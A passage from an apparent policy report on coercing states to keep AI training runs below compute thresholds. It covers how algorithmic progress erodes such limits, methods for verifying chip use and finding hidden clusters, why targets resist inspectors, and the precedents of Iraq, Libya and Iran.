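Algorithmic progress also makes a capability affordable to states and companies that were not part of the original dispute. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out an economic framework in which each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As better algorithms, cheaper hardware and spreading knowledge reduce the cost, more actors find the capability worth having. The gap widens between the number who want it and the number the enforcing governments will allow to have it. Enforcement can eventually require more than those governments can sustain, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

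MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $100 million, which few organisations can afford. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, matching the capability of that larger run would cost a million dollars after roughly 4.2 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that hardware also delivers 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. If both trends hold, it would take less than three and a half years.

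As algorithms improve, a compute threshold that one target accepts would protect the coercer less and less, even if the target complied perfectly. The coercer would have to make the same demand of more governments and be ready to use force against those that refused. The first target would also see others training models that it had agreed not to train.

Sytsma concludes that measures that raise the cost of a capability, such as export controls, can delay its spread but may not contain it permanently. Governments can extend the delay by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. They should use the delay to build defences and to control the other things needed to turn an AI capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become common. For a biological weapon, these might include materials and laboratory equipment. This advice suits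 a coercer that fears particular weapons better than one that fears superintelligence, because nobody can list in advance what a superintelligence would need to do harm.

If a threshold can only delay a program, the coercer could demand it for a fixed period, for example no training run above 10^24 FLOP for three years. The target would know in advance everything it was giving up, and the coercer would not have to lower the limit if the period ended before algorithmic progress eroded it. With a hundredfold margin, erosion takes about four years if algorithms improve threefold a year and just over one if they improve 60-fold. A temporary limit would fit Hendrycks and Khoja's hope of delaying dangerous projects until states can reach an agreement they can verify. But the target could spend the period improving its methods and buying chips, then start a far larger run on the day the limit expired.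 If the coercer had neither an agreement nor adequate defences by then, it would face the original threat again, from a target with better algorithms.

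## Verifying that no run exceeds the threshold

A limit on training, temporary or permanent, is of little use to a coercer that can't tell whether the target is keeping to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The United States could then attack a state that had complied, or it could miss a real breach and face the danger it had fought to prevent.

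Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Monitors must prevent forbidden use of the chips they already watch, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight proposals for verifying limits on AI and found that most of the attention goes to chips already under monitoring, but they expect verification to fail first at finding undeclared chips.

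*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the target. National technical means, such as satellite images, need little or no access to the target's territory. Inspections need its permission, and some methods depend on rules about the chips. The distinction matters more in coercion than in an ordinary treaty, because a coercer can count only on methods that don't need the target's permission.

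### Watching declared chips

The simplest method is to send inspectors. The target lists its data centers and the chips in them, the inspectors check a sample against the list, and cameras record anyone adding or removing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that this could start immediately if the target granted access. But it would be a large job, because millions of AI chips already exist and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where those chips went.

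Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are doing. For that, monitors could use compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit:

1. The operator records every job that its chips run.
2. Monitors estimate the cluster's total output from the number of chips and from measurements such as power use.
3. They re-run parts of some recorded jobs in a separate data center that both sides trust. If the results match, the jobs took place as recorded.
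4. They add up the confirmed jobs and check whether the remaining time would be enough for a forbidden run.

Monitors can accept less unexplained time when the limit is lower. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 10,000 H100 chips from the earlier examples performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Under a limit of 10^26, monitors could rule out a breach at the site even with more than three quarters of that year unexplained, but under a limit of 10^24 they would have to account for more than 99% of it. A target with a million such chips could reach 10^24 FLOP using less than a ten-thousandth of its yearly capacity.

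Re-running jobs also requires access to code and often to the model itself. Scher and Thiergart think governments might by then guard this information as closely as they guard the locations of their nuclear weapons.

Restricting the connections between chips would avoid that problem. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange parameter updates, whereas answering text queries takes much less communication. Inspectors could have the operator divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with minor changes to existing equipment. The restriction might prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video, and it would work less well if new training methods needed less communication.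 Each group could also still train a model on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 60 years to reach 10^26, so the method suits a high limit better than a low one.

Other methods would put a monitor next to the AI chip, such as a small secure processor in the same sealed case. The case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor might record samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the operator's records, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. Manufacturers could eventually build these functions into the chips themselves. Both sides would have to trust that nobody had planted a secret weakness in the design.

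A target would have further reason to worry because some of these designs would also let an outside authority switch chips off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises caution about monitoring tools that can double as enforcement tools, and suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. A target that accepted such a device from its attacker alone would give the attacker an easier way to strike.

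Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They expect a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. The estimates below draw on their work and on Scher and Thiergart's.

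| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and a chip registry | Declared chips stay where they are | Ready, given access |
| Restricted connections between chips | Chips can't join a large run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running declared jobs | Declared jobs really took place | Needs a data center both sides trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Declared jobs match the cluster's activity | Needs research and testing |
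| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Up to two years to develop, then installation |
| Monitoring built into new chips | What the chip is doing | Perhaps three to five years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach, including hidden sites | Nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could not verify rules on data-center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that algorithms improve rapidly and that developers can efficiently spread training over many sites. The three reports are not fully independent, since they share some authors, and Baker and colleagues' report is a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. All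 three also assume that states want an agreement, so a coercer should expect verification to take longer.

As a last resort, monitors could insist that the target cut power to its chips. A chip without power can't train anything, and inspectors can easily check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that keeping declared chips from forbidden use is solvable. But the target would lose every other use of its chips, so a demand to end large training runs would become a demand to shut down the data centers.

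### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors could register each chip when it is made and follow it through packaging and shipping to a monitored data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

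How much this helps depends on who is coercing whom. Most of these companies are based in the United States or in places friendly to it, so Washington could probably persuade them to report their shipments. China, the coercer in Delaney's analysis, would have much less influence over them. If the target makes chips in its own factories, either coercer would need access to those factories too.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect supply-chain tracking to keep working even if the limit falls, at least while nobody can build a secret factory that can make frontier chips. But each missing chip matters more under a lower limit. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 8,000 H100s, but about 80 could reach 10^24 in the same time. Tracking new chips also doesn't cover chips the target already owns.

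### Finding undeclared chips

Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It was looking only for large sites. It has traced far more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the other 4.5 million can also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

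This gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is too high to be reassuring. If each of those million chips matched an H100 and they all worked together, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Nobody has shown that such a cluster exists, and the missing chips probably have many owners.

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW of electricity, which turns into heat. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external equipment.

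Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The sample is too small to establish the smallest site that satellites could find, and intelligence agencies may have better secret methods. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, suggesting that a search for undeclared sites might work above about 50,000 chips.

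Electricity records could narrow the search, but the coercer would need the target's power companies to provide them. A steady 10 MW load could also belong to a factory, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. There are many more candidates at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW.

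These detection limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the target is, Koopmanschap and Barten find that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain. It is still more relevant to a coercer than the limits for unhidden sites, because a target that plans to break an agreement it accepted under attack will probably hide the forbidden cluster.

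### The limit a coercer could police alone

The detection estimates are for the size of a cluster, not a run's total compute. The table relates the two, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | 790 years | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years | Difficult |
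| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years | Likely, unless the target hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | Likely, and harder to hide |

Suppose the coercer has only satellites and can find any site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site just below that size would need almost ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP and about eight years to reach 10^27. The coercer could therefore police a limit of 10^27 with some confidence and a limit of 10^26 with much less. If the target hid a site ten times larger, it could reach 10^27 in less than ten months. It could also combine several smaller sites in one run, as Harack and colleagues assume.

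Cautious proposals call for much lower limits. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, but a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed that in about a month, probably without being detected by satellite. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to police, but it would have permitted Grok 4. It could also be insufficient even if everyone complied, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, verifying a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule achieves its purpose.

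Lowering the threshold adds a safety margin that can make up for slow inspections of declared sites, but a hidden site of just under 10,000 H100s can perform almost 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year whatever the threshold is. A lower threshold would restrict a target that obeyed it without reducing what a cheating target could do undetected.

A lower limit also leaves less time to respond. If a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s switched to forbidden training, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and inspectors who visited monthly might not learn of it for weeks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cautions that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information rather than a warning. To enforce a low limit in time, the coercer would need continuous monitoring or the right to approve runs in advance, and either would require the target's cooperation.

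### Why a target might refuse inspectors

The target could remove most doubts by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to this. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. In their model, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

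minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ maximum monitoring that is safe to allow.

An agreement needs more inspection if cheating could succeed quickly, bring a large advantage or look like permitted activity. States will accept less inspection if the inspected sites contain other secrets. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

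Coe and Vaynman support the model with historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit air forces, because civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft. Inspectors could have monitored those factories, but Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed how poorly prepared its defenses were.

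Cold War negotiators faced the same difficulty. Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections, but could not reliably follow mobile missiles. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections at any place and time, then decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The two sides agreed on more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether an outgoing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

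Daley places AI clusters between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to identify, and biotechnology, where a fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large AI cluster is visible, but the same machines may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. Inspectors checking whether a run stayed below the limit could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

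Coercion increases the risk because the state asking for this information is already attacking the target's data centers. Coe and Vaynman note that inspections can provide targeting intelligence for limited strikes, and a complete chip registry would show the coercer where to strike next. Scher and colleagues' treaty would gather chips into monitored facilities, making them easier to watch but also easier to destroy. Admitting inspectors to the largest sites reveals little, since the coercer can already see those from space, but the target risks much more by revealing the small or secret sites that the coercer most needs to know about.

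Inspectors could also steal methods. AI Frontiers warns that little separates watching a rival's progress from copying it. New technology doesn't necessarily help, because *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that the information that confirms compliance can also give the other side a military advantage. Daley applies this argument to AI, suggesting that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with data on power use and hiring. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

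A neutral inspectorate could tell the coercer only whether any run exceeded the threshold. The target would still have to trust the inspectorate to keep out the coercer's spies. The United States reportedly placed spies among United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

### How much doubt to accept

Even good inspections can't prove that no forbidden run has taken place, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

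Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap between three and seven can't by itself explain why the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned other tests but left out underground ones, which would have needed intrusive inspections.

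Under a compute threshold, the governments would similarly have to decide how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. Technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but not to a single one. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. He says a cycle can then develop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Critics cite that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

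Daley describes an agreement in which both sides want early warning of each other's progress, and he accepts that verification can't create a common interest where none exists. In coercion, only the coercer decides whether the evidence is adequate. It could demand more after every inspection, and a target that expects this has less reason to admit the first inspectors. The coercer could ease this concern by stating in its original demand which sites it wants to see, how often, and what findings would satisfy it. But nothing would force it to keep to that standard if its government later came under pressure to be stricter.

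### The circularity objection

In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis found a circularity that applies equally to any compute threshold too low to monitor from outside. The coercer needs inspections to detect a breach, but it gets them only if its threat has already succeeded.

The coercer could instead demand access for inspectors and threaten known data centers, or assets unrelated to AI, if the target refuses. Both sides could easily see whether it had refused. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a state is breaking the rules if it won't cooperate with verification, as they can in nuclear disputes.

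Abecassis considers this option too, but calls it apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. He says a coercer would need to scrutinise anything it learned this way very carefully before trusting it. A refusal to admit inspectors can also be misleading, since a state may be protecting unrelated secrets, as Britain did between the wars. Inspectors who are admitted can examine only the sites they know about, so the coercer still has to worry about hidden chips.

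Verification could also make the attacks hard to end. A coercer that wants proof of compliance won't stop until it has seen the target's sites, and the target has good reason to keep those sites secret until the attacks stop. The coercer could offer to suspend its attacks while inspectors work, but it would give up pressure in return for a promise of access, and the target would have to trust the coercer not to use what the inspectors found.

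### Checking compliance without learning secrets

Optimists respond that a state can prove some things without revealing others. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say an ideal scheme would show that a state is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible in this way.

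Harack and colleagues propose that engineers install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each state's data centers, and that the states build another data center that both have verified. It could check the records with software that both sides had approved. Scher and Thiergart explain that such a facility could, in principle, report only whether a declared job was genuine and whether it met the rules. The coercer might learn that a run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP without seeing the model, the data or the code.

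This would work like the sensor at the missile factory. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would raise the maximum monitoring that the target could safely allow. Harack and colleagues argue that digital verification need not be harder than physical verification, since cryptography already supports verification systems across the internet. But the hardware matters as much as the cryptography, because the target's engineers would have physical access to the monitoring devices.

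Daley agrees that, under stated assumptions, a well-designed protocol can limit what its own output reveals. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. That work doesn't show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state, and he calls that claim conjecture. A protocol also can't control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

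Minimal disclosure also protects the target better against theft than against attack, because bombing a data center requires only its location, not the model's code. Chips that reported only their general location might help somewhat, but the largest data centers would remain visible. Private checks on declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones, so the coercer would still depend on intelligence, informants and shipping records to find those.

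Verification also gets harder with time. If the hardware takes five years to develop and install, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would by then take about 4 × 10^23. About 33 H100s could do that much computation in a year, far too few for a satellite to find. The coercer would then depend almost entirely on having tracked individual chips from the start.

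The two states could shorten the delay by testing the equipment before any crisis. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring concepts that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues that AI developers and governments don't have that long. He proposes short, repeated exercises to learn what candidate systems can detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. States could start these exercises separately or unofficially, without first agreeing on a limit.

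## Technical limits demanded by force in Iraq, Libya and Iran

Between 1991 and 2026 the United States and its partners used force or sanctions to demand technical limits on missiles, weapons material and uranium enrichment from Iraq, Libya and Iran. Each government had to decide whether meeting a stated condition would end the pressure, as a government facing a compute threshold would.

### Iraq: an end state with a veto

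UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the ceasefire terms after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any material usable in a nuclear weapon. It had 15 days to declare what it owned. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, ran the rest. They were to destroy or remove what they found, then keep monitoring Iraq's industry.

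In return, the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed these steps. A separate paragraph of the resolution covered the ban on selling goods to Iraq and let the Council consider the Iraqi government's general policies and practices. Only the export ban therefore had a technical end state, and ending it still depended on a Council decision that the United States could veto.

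American officials soon indicated that they would use this power. In May 1991 Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, said that all possible sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone, and President George H. W. Bush took the same position later that month. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 President Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support efforts to remove Saddam's government.

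In the earlier calculation, a target complies if (p − q) × C is greater than V. If sanctions were going to continue whatever Iraq did about its weapons, q equaled p, and (p − q) × C was zero. Compliance still had some value, because Iraq could hope that France and Russia would gradually weaken the embargo and had reason to fear new attacks, but the United States had greatly reduced the reward for it.

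These statements can't explain how the cheating began, because Iraq was already cheating before Gates spoke in May 1991. In its first declaration, that April, Iraq denied having a biological weapons program and left out its secret work on enriching uranium.

### Why Iraq could not prove a negative

Resolution 687 gave inspectors broad rights, but Iraq often resisted giving them access. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. That September Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found documents about nuclear weapons design. In later years inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and installed cameras and sensors in factories.

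In the summer of 1991 Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of the weapons it hadn't declared, and it kept poor records of what it had done. Inspectors were trying to work out a balance:

weapons remaining = weapons made or imported − weapons used − weapons destroyed

An error in any term on the right carries over to the answer. The method worked well for large, countable objects, and inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. It worked much worse for shells and biological agents, which can be regrown from a small sample. If a state had filled 100,000 shells (an invented figure) and its records were accurate to within 1%, up to 1,000 could be missing without anyone having lied.

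By then, honesty also carried risks for Iraq. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over many documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. These disclosures brought Iraq closer to compliance but also proved that its earlier declarations had been false. A state that reveals past violations may satisfy the inspectors, or it may give its enemies grounds for more punishment. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studies the Iraqi program, calls this the "cheater's dilemma" in a 2020 article of that name.

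Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed it for four days that December. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under the threat of an invasion. They soon found that Iraq had breached one of the clearest limits in Resolution 687, which capped missile range at 150 kilometres. Iraq's own test data showed that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown as far as 183 kilometres. Iraq replied that the missile would not fly as far with all its equipment on board. Both sides had accepted the 150-kilometre limit for 12 years but still disagreed about how to measure a missile's range. Iraq gave way and had destroyed about 70 of the missiles by the time the inspectors left in March 2003, days before the invasion.

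The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search for weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had therefore met most of the technical terms of Resolution 687 before the coalition invaded. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended. If so, disarmament alone would not have made the coalition safe, and its safety would have depended heavily on the permanent monitoring that the resolution also required.

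### Libya: a bargain that held for seven years

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The nuclear part was easy to define and check. Libya had bought its enrichment equipment abroad and had barely begun to assemble it, so American aircraft could fly the most sensitive items out of the country in January 2004. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

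Libya had already settled its other main dispute, over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. UN sanctions over the bombing ended in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation. The pressures over weapons and terrorism were therefore less entangled than the two sets of demands on South Africa in Pauly's study of coercion. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that the bargain also depended on restraint by the coercers, who sought to change Libya's policies and gave up trying to remove its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

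In March 2011, during an uprising against Gaddafi, the Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians. In April, the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO aircraft kept attacking until rebels killed him in October. The new government then found chemical shells that Gaddafi had never declared and inspectors had missed.

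Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. That month, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its own.

Defenders of the bargain reply that the intervention had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Nobody had promised Gaddafi protection against his own population, and a program years away from producing a bomb could not have deterred NATO in 2011. The bargain also gave him seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition he would not otherwise have had. These arguments are plausible, and they make Libya weak evidence that coercers break their word. But a government deciding whether to disarm also has to consider whether doing so will leave it easier to attack in any later dispute. Libya is better evidence that a bargain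 over one dispute does little to restrain coercers in another.

### Iran: a number with a physical meaning

The 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and five other powers contained the most precise limits of the three cases. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes through the centrifuges. The agreement also limited the number and type of centrifuges for somewhat shorter periods. The Obama administration estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

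These numbers can be compared with the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb. Three hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contain roughly 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, about 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its rough measure of a bomb's worth. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

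A coercing state can also use the percentages to calculate how much enrichment work each limit leaves before weapons grade, at about 90%. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, which they calculate from the amounts and enrichment levels of the material going in and out. If a plant starts from natural uranium and discards waste at 0.3%, material at 3.67% has already had about 64% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and material at 60% has had about 98%. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an AI model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

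President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied with the limits. His administration demanded an end to all enrichment, along with changes to Iran's missile program and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021.

The advantage of demanding zero enrichment is that inspectors need to find only one working centrifuge to establish a breach, whereas a state allowed to enrich to 3.67% keeps the machines and staff it would need to go further. But the demand requires a state to give up much more. In October 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called enrichment an inseparable part of the nuclear process and ruled out abandoning it, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium* (2026).

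The United States has repeatedly changed the enrichment limit it demands of Iran. In April 2025 the American negotiator Steve Witkoff suggested that Iran could enrich to 3.67%, then said a day later that it had to eliminate enrichment. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) lists several positions the administration took over the following year and a half. *Iran will be able to enrich 'for nonmilitary purposes'* (JNS, 2026) reports Trump's offer of June 2026.

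| Date | American position on enrichment in Iran |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Suspend all enrichment (with the rest of the Security Council) |
| 2015 | Up to 3.67% for 15 years |
| 2018 | None |
| April 2025 | Up to 3.67%, then none |
| April 2026 | None, described as a "red line" |
| May 2026 | A 20-year suspension |
| June 2026 | Low levels with no military use |
| October 2026 | "Meaningful" reductions in capacity |
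| November 2026 | Up to 3.67%, according to an unconfirmed report |

The evidence for the last position is a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, which cited unnamed sources. Some of these changes are ordinary bargaining, in which a coercer first demands zero and later accepts a higher limit. A target has little to fear when demands shrink. But in 2018 the demand grew after Iran had complied, and Iran has since had reason to doubt that any limit will last.

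### War aims during the fighting

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, between rounds of American-Iranian negotiations. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting ended after 12 days with no agreement on enrichment. Trump declared the program "obliterated", but in February 2026 his aides justified a second war by saying that Iran had been weeks away from a bomb, according to AP's *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026).

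That war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes that killed Khamenei. Its aims changed almost at once. Mint's *Trump's shifting goals for Iran complicate military's mission* recounts that on the second day the White House endorsed a senator's statement that the war was meant to reduce the nuclear and missile threat, not to change the regime. Hours later Trump urged Iranians to take back their country.

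On 6 March Trump demanded "unconditional surrender". His press secretary said that he alone would determine when Iran had reached that state, whether or not Iran said so. *Trump's demands for ending Iran war shift* (Liptak, Bertrand et al., 2026) contrasts this with Pentagon briefings the same week, in which officials told Congress that the mission was narrowly about missile launchers. Iran could have given up its launchers, but it could not tell how to meet a condition that depended on Trump's judgment.

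By late March Trump had mostly stopped calling for an uprising and was describing an agreement with no enrichment, which he said Iran had accepted. Iran publicly denied that talks were taking place. KIOS's *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time* (2026) finds that he consistently pursued one aim, preventing Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon. It also describes a new aim, reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers that Iran had largely closed in retaliation for the attacks. By August this was among the main US goals, according to AP, so the coercion had created a dispute that a nuclear concession could not settle.

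A coercer that demands "no nuclear weapon" still has to say what would count as achieving it. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* quotes a November 2026 speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio defined victory as Iran never having a nuclear weapon "one way or the other", even if that meant leaving it without the money for one. Under that definition, lifting sanctions would itself be dangerous, even though it is the main thing the United States can offer in return for a limit.

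### What inspectors could still verify

Before June 2025 the IAEA knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and where it was. The day after the fighting ended, Iranian lawmakers voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. *Nuclear watchdog chief announces breakthrough on Iran monitoring* (UN News, 2025) describes a September 2025 deal that set out procedures for resuming inspections, including reports on the bombed sites and the material in them. But inspectors had still not returned to those sites in November 2026, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA meeting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

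In September 2026, the agency could visit only the Bushehr power plant. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency reported that November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. Officials believe the 60% uranium lies under the bombed sites. Iran had also told the agency about a further enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the June 2025 war, but the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

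Iran gives two reasons for refusing inspections. It told the IAEA that they could not restart while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, also suggested that the agency's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Inspectors who examined the ruins would indeed learn which strikes had failed. Iran wants the threat removed before it opens the sites, but the United States wants to see them first. The bombing has destroyed equipment, but it has also deprived the United States of the measurements it would need to know whether Iran had met a limit.

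### A settlement that did not last

A ceasefire followed in April 2026, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) reproduces its 14 points. Both sides declared a permanent end to military operations and promised not to threaten or use force against each other. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. It would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, by a procedure still to be agreed.

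The memorandum left the limit on enrichment to a final deal, which the two sides were to negotiate within 60 days, and froze Iran's nuclear program in the meantime. The United States had to start lifting its naval blockade and allow Iranian oil sales before those negotiations could begin. This order makes sense for a target that fears a broken promise, because the target receives something before it gives up its main asset. But the coercer had to give up pressure before knowing what limit it would get.

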